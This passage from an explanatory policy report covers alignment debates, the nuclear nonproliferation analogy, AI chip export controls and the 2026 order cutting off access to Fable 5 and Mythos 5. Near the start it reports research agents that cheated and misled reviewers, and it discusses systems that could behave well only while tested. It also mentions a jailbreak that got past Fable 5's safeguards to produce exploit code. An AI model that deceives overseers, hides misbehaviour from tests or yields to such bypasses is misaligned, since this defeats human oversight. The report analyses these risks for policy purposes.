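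Chen and colleagues' agents also gave some reason for distrust. Of the 1,601 methods they proposed, 39 involved cheating. Most of these cases were harmless attempts to get a lucky score by resubmitting the same method, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a plan that broke the rules. None of the methods the paper reports came from cheating, but the agents didn't try very hard to avoid detection, and a stronger or more determined agent might succeed.

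Defenders of the plan would start with research that people can check. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes using agents to do a huge amount of experimental work on evaluation. The agents would test ways of judging research by its content and by how agents produced it, look for signs of scheming, and study how models behave in situations unlike their training. People would then have better tools when they had to judge work that is harder to check.

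This is a good answer to the objection that automation must rely on blind trust. The results on known failures show that the first stage is practical, but not yet that tools developed on checkable problems work on problems that can't be checked. Speed is another problem. Chen and colleagues could test hundreds of ideas because each took half an hour of training, but some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. They warn that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get. Alignment would not catch up even if agents sped up both kinds of research equally.

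### Two views of how hard alignment is

People who expect ordinary, iterative work to be enough think that problems will appear in mild forms before they become catastrophic, so developers can fix each one and apply what they learned to the next model. The hacking incidents partly support this view. Anthropic had already described milder cases of biased reasoning and recklessness in earlier models, and the rate of biased reasoning has since fallen across its production models. OpenAI also released GPT-6.2 Astra only seven weeks after shelving its predecessor, but Mowshowitz complains that the new model is too good at pleasing AI graders, so it is unclear what the extra work improved.

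MIRI, which wants a global halt, thinks this process will fail when it matters most. Iteration requires surviving each mistake, but once a system can prevent people from correcting it, they may not get another chance after the first serious failure. Methods that worked on weaker systems might not carry over, and a system that could recognise a test might behave well until it no longer had to. MIRI expects alignment to take longer than the time available without a halt, though it does not say that alignment is impossible.

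Many people hold a position between the two. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi writes that alignment techniques are improving but capabilities are improving faster, so the risk keeps rising even though no disaster has happened. Anthropic wants slower development so that safety research can keep up. Its *Risk Report* (2026) argues, partly from experience with earlier models, that severe hidden misalignment is unlikely in current ones. The report also acknowledges that dangerous tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, which is close to MIRI's objection.

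The evidence from 2026 favours the iterative view on how to repair known faults, but it also supports the sceptics' doubts that tests will reliably find new ones. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the behaviour but did not foresee how far Mythos 5 would go.

Some further results would help to settle the dispute:

- Before training a model, a developer could publish a forecast of which failures it will show and how often. Chen and colleagues suggest training a forecaster on earlier generations for this purpose. A run of accurate forecasts would support the iterative view, and a run of surprises like Mythos 5 would count against it.
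- One team could secretly give a model a harmful goal and challenge another team to find it. The important figure is how the detection rate changes as models become more capable.
- Researchers could plant errors in alignment papers and measure how many the human and AI reviewers catch. This would test the worry about automated research directly.
- Developers could check whether alignment training still has its effect after months of further training on other tasks.

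Bad results in these experiments would change the argument more than good ones. If detection rates fell with each generation, training a much stronger model would be hard to defend. If they held steady, MIRI could still reply that people could have shut down every model tested. Critics can reasonably complain that this makes MIRI's position hard to refute by experiment, but testing it on the first system that people cannot shut down would be very dangerous.

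### What alignment would not solve

Even if alignment research fully succeeded, serious dangers would remain because an aligned system would still serve developers and users with bad goals. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. OpenAI says that Astra, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without step-by-step guidance. Developers can train a model to refuse such requests, but that puts their wishes ahead of the user's, and it works only while they control the model. It also doesn't protect against a developer or government that wants to misuse its own system.

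The second danger is concentration of power. Anyone who wants to seize or keep control of a country needs the cooperation of many soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse or leak the plan. Obedient AI systems that could do these people's jobs would remove the need for their cooperation. Alignment might make the danger worse, because AI systems that reliably obey would be more useful to a would-be dictator. If the resulting regime could never be removed, it would be an existential catastrophe, even though the AI had followed its instructions.

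Alignment doesn't remove the reasons for war either. Rival governments could each have AI that follows orders perfectly and still fear that the other was about to gain a decisive military advantage. Either might then attack first, or hand more decisions to its systems to act faster. Governments that trusted their own AI would also have one less reason to slow down.

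## Nuclear nonproliferation and how far the comparison with AI holds

Owners could misuse even well-aligned AI, so many proposals try to limit who can own the most dangerous systems. These proposals are usually modeled on nuclear nonproliferation, a combination of a treaty, inspections, export controls and alliances that has helped keep the number of nuclear-armed states at nine.

### How the nuclear regime works

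In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch, speaking for the United States, proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every nuclear activity that could lead to a bomb, starting with the uranium mines. The plan drew on the work of American experts, who had concluded that inspections would never give enough security while rival governments ran the plants. Baruch also wanted to stop any country from vetoing the punishment of a violator. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place. The Soviet Union wanted the United States to destroy them first, and would not give up its veto. The plan failed, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

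Governments negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. It has been in force since 1970 and has 191 members, according to the United Nations' *Eleventh NPT Review Conference* (2026). The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) and commits them to pursue disarmament. The other members promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections, and in return they can share in civilian nuclear technology.

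The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections, known as safeguards. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) explains that they concentrate on uranium and plutonium because getting enough of either in weapon-usable form is the hardest step in making a bomb. Each state reports how much material it has and where. Inspectors count items, weigh containers, measure radiation and take samples for laboratory analysis. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched the stored material. This verification cost about $150 million in 2022, slightly less than Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution.

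Inspectors can check a large store without measuring everything precisely. If a state had removed a little plutonium from one in ten of its containers, 22 containers picked at random would have a 90% chance of including at least one that had been tampered with. The IAEA aims for a detection rate of 90–95% for the most sensitive material.

Export controls are another barrier. Since the 1970s, groups of supplier states have kept what the IAEA's safeguards glossary calls a "trigger list" of materials and equipment that they export to non-nuclear states only under safeguards. The Nuclear Suppliers Group also controls exports of dual-use goods, which have ordinary industrial uses but could help a weapons programme.

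Alliances reduce countries' need for their own nuclear weapons. Japan, South Korea and most NATO members rely on the United States to deter a nuclear attack on them. In the 1970s the United States used South Korea's dependence on this protection to make it abandon a weapons programme. But a promise of security can fail. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to give up the Soviet warheads on its territory in exchange for assurances that Russia later broke by invading.

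### From kilograms to a warning period

The IAEA plans inspections around the "significant quantity", its estimate of the material needed for one nuclear weapon. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 (the isotope that sustains a chain reaction) in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors try to detect that this much material is missing before a state could turn it into a bomb.

The deadline for detecting a diversion of nuclear material rests on pessimistic assumptions, according to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. They assume that the state already has the secret facilities it needs, has tested its processes with substitute materials, and has built the non-nuclear parts of the weapon. It only has to convert the diverted material into bomb components, so inspectors should detect the diversion within roughly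 the time that conversion takes. In practice, the goal is one month for separated plutonium and highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium still inside spent fuel, and twelve months for less enriched uranium.

Breakout time is how long a state would need to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium if it stopped complying:

breakout time = enrichment work needed / enrichment work the plant can do per year

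Engineers measure enrichment work in separative work units (SWU). Producing 25 kg of uranium-235 at 90% enrichment from natural uranium takes about 5,400 SWU. A plant with 5,000 early-model centrifuges, each doing about one SWU a year, would need about thirteen months. The 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme allowed roughly that many centrifuges, and the American negotiators wanted a breakout time of at least a year. If inspectors visited monthly and caught a breach at their next visit, other governments would have about a year to respond before Iran had the material, and longer before it had a working weapon.

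This warning period is much shorter if the state already has partly enriched uranium. With about 50 kg of uranium at 60% enrichment, the same plant needs to do only about 60 SWU, which takes less than a week, so a monthly inspection could come too late. The IAEA estimated that Iran had about 440 kg at this level before Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. Critics cited by Baker also say that a bomb could need only a half to an eighth of the official quantity of material, and halving the material needed would halve the breakout time.

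### The record so far

In 1963 President Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them now. South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them, and Libya gave up its weapons programme in 2003. According to Baker, no state is known to have acquired a nuclear weapon while it belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and none has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under the standard inspections.

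States that wanted a bomb, such as Iraq, Iran, Libya and Syria, built secret facilities. The IAEA failed to notice them because its standard agreements were meant to check only declared sites. Iraq's secret programme used buildings next to ones that inspectors were visiting. It nearly produced a bomb, and other governments discovered how far it had got only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The negotiators of the original inspection system had assumed that intelligence agencies would find secret sites, or that building them would be too difficult.

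The Non-Proliferation Treaty failed in a different way in North Korea, where early inspections revealed that the country had processed more plutonium than it had admitted, but years of diplomacy did not stop its weapons program. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined.

After the Iraqi case, governments negotiated the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors visit almost any location in a country and take samples. States can choose whether to adopt it. In 2024, 137 states had both a protocol and a comprehensive inspection agreement, but the IAEA could conclude for only 75 of them that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

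Baker finds no major failure under the protocol, but it has barely been tested. Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapons programme while applying the protocol. Inspectors discovered undeclared activities there but could not establish the details. This single partial success is weak evidence that the system would usually catch a state determined to cheat.

Scholars disagree about how much credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves. A 2016 statistical study by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu found that members were less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, even after trying to correct for the possibility that countries joined because they didn't want a bomb anyway. The historian Francis Gavin gives more weight to American strategy, which combined alliances with pressure on friends as well as enemies. Etel Solingen, another political scientist,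 emphasises domestic politics, since leaders who want foreign trade and investment have reasons to avoid a weapons programme.

All of these explanations could be partly right. The treaty gave governments some assurance that their neighbours would not acquire nuclear weapons, and it gave Washington a rule to enforce. But it can't explain the whole difference between today's nine nuclear states and the 25 Kennedy warned of, and a similar AI treaty might do much less without such alliances.

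The nonproliferation regime is in poor shape in 2026. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February without a successor. In May the NPT's review conference failed to agree on a final document for the third time in a row. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that an important reason was a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the American and Israeli attacks on its inspected sites. The five recognised nuclear states worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (Kimball, 2026) says that governments still voice strong support for the treaty but have done too little to follow through.

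### How AI compares

Frontier AI depends on advanced chips somewhat as a bomb depends on fissile material. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* calls compute one of the most promising things to monitor, and gives several reasons. Training a frontier model takes a huge amount of compute. Chips fill large, visible data centres, and governments can count them or withhold them, whereas data and algorithms are easy to copy. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips. Uranium and nuclear plants come from many more suppliers, so in this respect AI may be easier to control.

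| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce physical input | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Advanced chips, mostly from one manufacturer |
| Ease of hiding | States have hidden plants for years, but nuclear material emits radiation and leaves traces | Large data centres are visible, but chips leave no such traces and a secret training run could use many small sites |
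| Ease of copying | Every bomb needs its own material | Anyone who obtains a model's parameters can copy them |
| Civilian value | Reactors can run on fuel that is not enriched enough for a bomb | The same model can do office work and find security flaws |
| Ownership | Mostly governments and closely regulated utilities | Mostly private companies in competition |
| Recognising a breach | Missing material, unexplained particles or a test explosion | A training run above an agreed limit, or a dangerous ability that tests may miss |

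The biggest problem with applying nuclear-style accounting to AI is that models can be copied. Nuclear accounting can detect theft because stolen material is missing from the inventory. A thief can copy a model and leave the original untouched, so an inspector who counted the files would find nothing wrong. Accounting for chips could help prevent someone from training a dangerous model, but it would do little to stop the model from spreading afterwards.

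AI also has no fixed equivalent of a significant quantity. Physics determines how much plutonium a bomb needs, but the compute needed to reach a given ability falls as researchers improve their methods. Suppose an agreement banned training runs above 10^26 operations. Ten thousand diverted chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would reach the limit in about 116 days. If better methods cut the compute needed by 90%, the same chips could train an equally capable model in less than 12 days and stay well under the limit.

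Breaches would also be harder to recognise. A worldwide network of sensors detected all six of North Korea's known nuclear tests, but training a model causes no explosion for such sensors to detect. The Scientific Advisory Board says researchers cannot yet reliably verify the inner workings of frontier models. Anthropic did not foresee the behaviour of Mythos 5, which shows that developers can miss a great deal even in their own models.

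Countries would have to give up more under an AI bargain than under the nuclear one, because AI has more civilian value. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep nuclear power, but if it gave up frontier AI it would also lose much of the economic benefit. Access to other countries' models might make up for this loss, as long as the country trusted the suppliers not to cut it off. Private ownership adds a worry about unequal treatment, which also came up in the nuclear negotiations. Non-nuclear states feared that inspections would put their industries at a disadvantage, so the nuclear-weapon states offered to accept safeguards on their own commercial plants.

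### The case for the analogy

Baker makes the strongest case for learning from the nuclear regime. He did most of his research as a contractor for OpenAI's policy research team, although the conclusions are his own. He looks only at rules for training models on very large numbers of specialised chips, and compares each likely obstacle with one that governments overcame in the nuclear case.

Developers may fear that inspectors will steal their secrets. But the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear missile bases were, and each stationed inspectors beside the other's missile factories to check what came out. Under New START, American and Russian inspectors counted warheads under soft covers that hid their design. AI inspections would also be expensive and disruptive, though Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost would be broadly similar to or lower than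 what states accept for nuclear safeguards.

Governments have no established laws or practices for inspecting AI, but they once had none for inspecting nuclear plants either. IAEA safeguards covered only research reactors at first, and later all declared plants. Inspectors gained strong powers to look for undeclared plants only after Iraq was found to have a secret nuclear weapons program.

Baker's optimism depends on researchers developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing private data, and on governments starting a limited inspection system that they could strengthen later. He does not try to show that a treaty would be desirable, or that rival governments would agree to one.

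The nuclear record also shows that imperfect inspections can be useful. The original inspection system repeatedly missed secret facilities, but every programme that hid them ended or came to light before it produced a bomb. This is encouraging for AI, although the result may depend on the fact that a bomb takes years to build.

### The case against it

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, states the main technical objection: "Training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". The company wants a verified slowdown or pause to be an option, but it warns that the inputs to AI are general-purpose and that anyone who cheated while others stopped could inherit the lead. It cites the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of American and Soviet missiles, as evidence that verification is possible, but adds that such regimes took decades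 to build and that AI leaves much less time. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* says that one of the great challenges for AI arms control is that the history of arms control is an inadequate model.

Nuclear verification was harder than the comparison with silos suggests. Satellites can photograph a silo, but inspectors have missed several secret enrichment plants, which are a closer match for secret training runs. Today's largest training clusters are probably easier to find than those plants were. But Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect cheats to evade a ban by splitting a run among many smaller data centres, perhaps with 5,000 chips each, so they recommend tracking the chips rather than searching for secret data centres.

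The political objection is harder to answer. The NPT let the five countries that already had nuclear weapons keep them and asked all other countries not to acquire them, whereas a limit on frontier AI would have to bind the United States and China, which lead the field. The Internet Governance Project's *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (2026) argues that governments could not enforce a pause on a sufficiently powerful country that refused to comply, and that an effective pause would require systematic surveillance and control of computing worldwide.

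The claim about surveillance is too broad for a system like Baker's, which would inspect data centres, not households. The claim about enforcement fits the nuclear record much better. Inspectors caught North Korea lying about its plutonium, but much stronger countries still did not prevent it from getting the bomb, and China or the United States would be far harder to coerce than North Korea.

Treaties between Washington and Moscow are a better precedent for a deal between the leading AI powers. They limited the two largest nuclear arsenals for decades, and both sides mostly complied. But the treaties were fragile. The United States left the INF Treaty in 2019 after accusing Russia of secretly developing a banned missile, and both countries let New START expire. The nuclear comparison is therefore more useful for designing AI inspections than for predicting whether rival powers would accept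 them.

### What an "IAEA for AI" would copy and invent

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders wrote that the world would probably need something like the IAEA for superintelligence, and the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said he favoured a similar idea. Such an agency could copy the IAEA's basic method by having states declare their advanced chips and where they keep them. Inspectors could count the chips and install cameras to check that none left the building. Scher and Thiergart think this could begin immediately if governments allowed access. Serial numbers, tamper-evident seals and random visits at short notice would also help.

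Suppliers of compute could help, as suppliers of nuclear equipment do. The Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government or an international body before training a highly capable model. Companies that rent out compute would verify the notification before granting access to large numbers of chips. At first this would apply only to large training runs, which would spare smaller developers the burden.

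Counting chips does not show what they are being used for. The agency would need a way to tell a forbidden training run from permitted inference without learning the developer's secrets. Special hardware might report on a chip's activity, but the Scientific Advisory Board found that expert opinion on such a system ranged from achievable in two years for tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

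The agency would also need authority to change its limits as training methods improved. IAEA members adopted some new inspection techniques by majority vote. Changes that national legislatures had to ratify took years longer and still don't apply everywhere. The founders of an AI agency could avoid some of this delay by letting technical staff revise the compute threshold within agreed bounds.

AI inspections would have to work much faster than nuclear inspections. For 2021, the IAEA was still evaluating whether undeclared nuclear materials or activities existed in 60 of the 132 states with both a comprehensive safeguards agreement and an Additional Protocol. A delay of months could be too long if a diverted cluster could finish a training run in weeks.

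The inspectors would also need access to the strongest countries. Nuclear-weapon states choose which of their civilian facilities the IAEA may inspect, and their military programmes are outside its safeguards. If an AI agency made the same exception for the leading AI powers, it could help keep dangerous systems from spreading to other countries but could not enforce a pause on the most advanced AI development. Governments might also worry that declaring their data centres would show rivals where to attack, especially since inspected sites in Iran have been bombed.

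Enforcement would be the hardest part to devise. The IAEA reports serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China both have a veto. An AI agency that worked the same way could expose a breach by either country but could not count on the council to punish it. In 1946, Baruch tried to remove the veto for nuclear violations, but the Soviet Union refused.

Shared ownership might reduce the need for punishment. The Scientific Advisory Board suggests that rival parties build and guard neutral data centres together, as trusted places for sensitive computing. Governments could first use them to test models or verify claims about training. Moving all frontier training there would be closer to Baruch's original plan, and would require countries to give up control of their most advanced projects.

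## Restricting access to AI chips and to the most capable models

Some governments and companies already restrict access to frontier AI, though no international agency controls who can build it. The United States limits sales of AI chips to China, and developers decide who may use their strongest models. These restrictions can reduce the number of people able to misuse a model or train another like it, and they can give everyone else time to prepare, but they don't make the model itself any safer.

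### Chips, weights and know-how

A government or group without frontier AI could acquire enough advanced chips to train its own model, or steal or download the weights (parameters) of a finished one. Know-how, such as how to choose training data or keep ten thousand chips working together, reduces the number of chips a developer needs but is no use without them.

| What spreads | How it spreads | Main control | Main weakness |
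|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Legal sales, smuggling, rental from a data centre abroad | Export licences | Buyers can hide who will use the chips |
| Weights | Theft, leaks, deliberate publication | Computer security, or a decision not to publish | Nobody can recall a copy |
| Know-how | Research papers, departing staff, espionage, a stronger model's answers | Secrecy, and limits on who may use the model | Much of it is already public |

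A company can rent AI chips in another country instead of buying them, and it can query a model without having its weights. Much of the legal argument in 2026 was about whether export controls can apply to this kind of remote use.

### The chip supply chain

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that the narrow supply chain for chips would make an international ban on superintelligence enforceable. Nvidia designs most of the leading AI chips, and TSMC makes nearly all of them. To print the finest circuits, chipmakers need extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. ASML depends in turn on the German company Zeiss, the only maker of mirrors precise enough to focus the light in these machines. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which sits beside the processor and feeds it data quickly. SK Hynix and Samsung in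 South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of this memory.

Governments can apply controls at any of these bottlenecks. A ban on selling finished chips takes effect quickly, but buyers can look for substitutes. A ban on selling chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect, but the effect lasts longer because buyers have to reproduce decades of specialised engineering. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell extreme ultraviolet machines to China. Chinese chipmakers can still make fairly advanced chips on older equipment by exposing each layer several times, but this costs more and ruins more chips.

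### American chip controls in late 2026

Since October 2022 the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has restricted China's ability to buy or make advanced chips. BIS reinforced the rules in October 2023. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory to the controls, and its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) widened its authority over goods that foreign companies make with American technology. *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, describes the aim as delaying China's development of advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry.

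President Trump relaxed this policy in December 2025 by agreeing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions that BIS set in January. Shipments to China could not exceed half the number of chips shipped to American customers for domestic use. An independent tester in the United States had to check the chips, and the US charged a 25% tariff on them as they passed through the country.

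Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside mainland China.

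By November the main obstacle to H200 sales in China was the Chinese government, which wanted Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips. The United States had approved ten buyers, but about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because China had withheld permission for large imports, according to Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*. Several internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Even 10,000 H200s provide substantial compute, enough for close to 10^26 operations in a hundred days at full capacity.

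Nvidia then stopped the licensed sales. It had sold China $2.4 billion worth of chips from the H200's generation in the previous quarter, and it gave no reason for stopping, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*.

Officials also seem to have licensed sales to some doubtful buyers. Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities* reports that the New York Times looked into New Matrix, an approved customer, and found that the building at its listed address was empty and its owners had ties to an investment firm under American restrictions. A licence offers little protection if officials don't know who will end up with the chips.

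In the week that Nvidia announced the halt, BIS closed what may have been a larger gap. Chinese companies could rent advanced chips in data centres outside China, and BIS had advised that renting out computing power did not count as an export. BIS (2026) now says that remote arrangements must not be used to get round the existing restrictions.

The new rule requires suppliers to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre in the world that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. That is about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's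 *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

At full capacity, 750 H200s would need more than four years to carry out 10^26 operations, so the limit is low enough to stop a frontier training run at one site. A customer who rented smaller amounts in many places would have to link them to train a single model, and BIS counts linked data centres together. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that the rule also applies when a data centre trains or supplies models for the restricted companies.

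BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion, with an exception for American companies. The legal basis for the remote-access rule is less certain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had earlier urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one.

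### Smuggling and location checks

Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) cites a $1 billion Chinese black market in AI chips, about 1% of the $98 billion it gives for China's expected AI spending in 2025. A US House committee concluded that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had bought restricted Nvidia chips through intermediaries in Singapore. This evidence suggests that some restricted chips get through but the controls still keep out most of what China might buy, although nobody can count undetected smuggling.

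Enforcement has been uneven. By July 2026, BIS had not added a company to its export blacklist since October 2025, the longest gap since 2008, according to S&P Global (2026). Meanwhile, it was asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million.

The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress in 2025, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. One method is to send a chip a coded message that only it can answer and time the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km in a millisecond, so a reply that comes back within 10 milliseconds must have come from within 1,000 km. A chip in Beijing could not reply to a server in Singapore that quickly, because the round trip of nearly 9,000 km takes at least 45 milliseconds.

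A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't make it arrive sooner, so the test is hard to fool unless someone extracts the chip's secret key. The test would show that a shipment had left Malaysia for China, but not that a Chinese company was renting chips that had stayed in Malaysia.

### Controls on models

Developers can release a model in stages. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because of its hacking ability and gave it to selected partners so they could fix flaws in important software before attackers found them. In June the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners at first. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reports that OpenAI agreed but said such a process should not become the long-term default. An executive order that month set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the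 government a model up to 30 days before release.

A staged release helps only until attackers get something equally capable elsewhere, so its value depends on how far other developers lag behind. It also works only if the weights stay secret. Fist, Khan and colleagues warn in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that weights will become more valuable to foreign intelligence services, rival companies and even AI agents as AI research becomes automated. They want American intelligence agencies to help companies monitor their software, keep sensitive information in separate compartments and mislead spies.

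The large size of model weights helps defenders. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes. A thief could send that out over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. If the company limits outgoing traffic from the servers that hold the weights to a hundredth of that speed, the theft takes more than 18 days, and security staff have a much better chance of noticing.

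Keeping a model's weights secret doesn't prevent distillation, in which a developer sends the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has often complained that DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories do this with its models, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes. Companies can verify customers' identities, look for accounts that ask questions in a systematic pattern, and hide the model's full reasoning. But paying customers need useful answers, which distillers can also train on, and a determined distiller can spread its questions over many accounts.

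None of these measures applies to an open-weight model. Its developer can't withdraw it, monitor its users or fix a weakness in copies that people have already downloaded. Publishing the weights also has benefits, because outside researchers can examine the model and users don't depend on one supplier. The January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of certain model weights, but the government never enforced it, and BIS removed that control in November 2026. Developers therefore mostly decide for themselves whether to publish.

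### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government went much further in June 2026, when it treated the use of a model as an export. On 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5, a version of the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work.

Anthropic received a US government order at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any exception and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire,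 Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Lutnick cited laws meant to keep civilian technology from foreign military intelligence but did not explain the specific danger. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. The model then identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them.

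Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could also write the exploit. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but the government has offered little evidence to counter these tests. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and that another part of the Commerce Department does such evaluations.

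On 26 June Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick warnings about serious jailbreaks, and compute for testing.

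Lawyers doubt that the order was legal. Export law covers the release of technology, but someone who uses Fable 5 sees its answers, not its weights or source code. The Harvard Law Review essay sees little merit in the argument that distillation makes access equivalent to release, because the rules on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States exclude compiled software, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Mayer Brown adds that BIS had issued three opinions since 2009 treating remote use of software as outside its control. One of Anthropic's customers sued on 23 June.

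The order was poorly targeted as a way to stop dangerous abilities from spreading. It cut off American defenders along with everyone else, while models with the same demonstrated ability stayed available. But it showed that a government can take a closed model out of use worldwide within hours, which it could never do with an open-weight model.

### How long a shortage of compute delays a developer

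Restrictions buy time, and the amount depends partly on how fast developers learn to do more with less compute. If a developer has only a fraction of the compute that a model needed, it can wait until better methods make up the difference:

delay in years = log(shortage) / log(yearly improvement in efficiency)

If algorithmic efficiency improves threefold a year, a tenfold shortage of compute delays the developer by log(10) / log(3), or about 2.1 years. At sixfold a year, the delay is about 1.3 years. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halves about every eight months, which is close to a threefold improvement a year. Its range of 5 to 14 months implies a delay of 1.4 to 3.9 years.

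The actual lag looks shorter. Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. In October 2025 it had estimated that open-weight models lagged by about three months on average. These figures are hard to reconcile because many of the best open-weight models come from China. They probably depend a good deal on the period and method. Both estimates predate the licensed H200 sales and the frontier models released later in 2026.

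At threefold yearly progress, a seven-month lag corresponds to a shortage of only about 1.9-fold. If China's real shortage is much larger, something else must be narrowing the gap. Smuggling, rented chips, distillation and published research could all contribute. Benchmarks may also understate the lag, because a model can match a stronger one on standard tests and still do worse on long, unfamiliar tasks.

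The formula leaves out a lot:

- It assumes the follower's supply of chips never grows. If it doubles every year while efficiency triples, the combined improvement is sixfold, and the delay falls from 2.1 years to 1.3.
- It gives the time needed to reach the leader's present level. The leader will have moved on by then.
- Discovering better methods takes experiments, and experiments need chips. A developer short of compute may improve more slowly unless it can copy others.
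- A country with a tenth of the chips can run only about a tenth as many copies of the same model. This matters more as AI agents take over research, hacking or military planning.

Chip controls may therefore continue to limit how much AI a country can use after they no longer limit how good its best model is. That would still reduce some military dangers, but it would protect less against a small group that needs only one copy of a dangerous model.

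### The case for resilience instead

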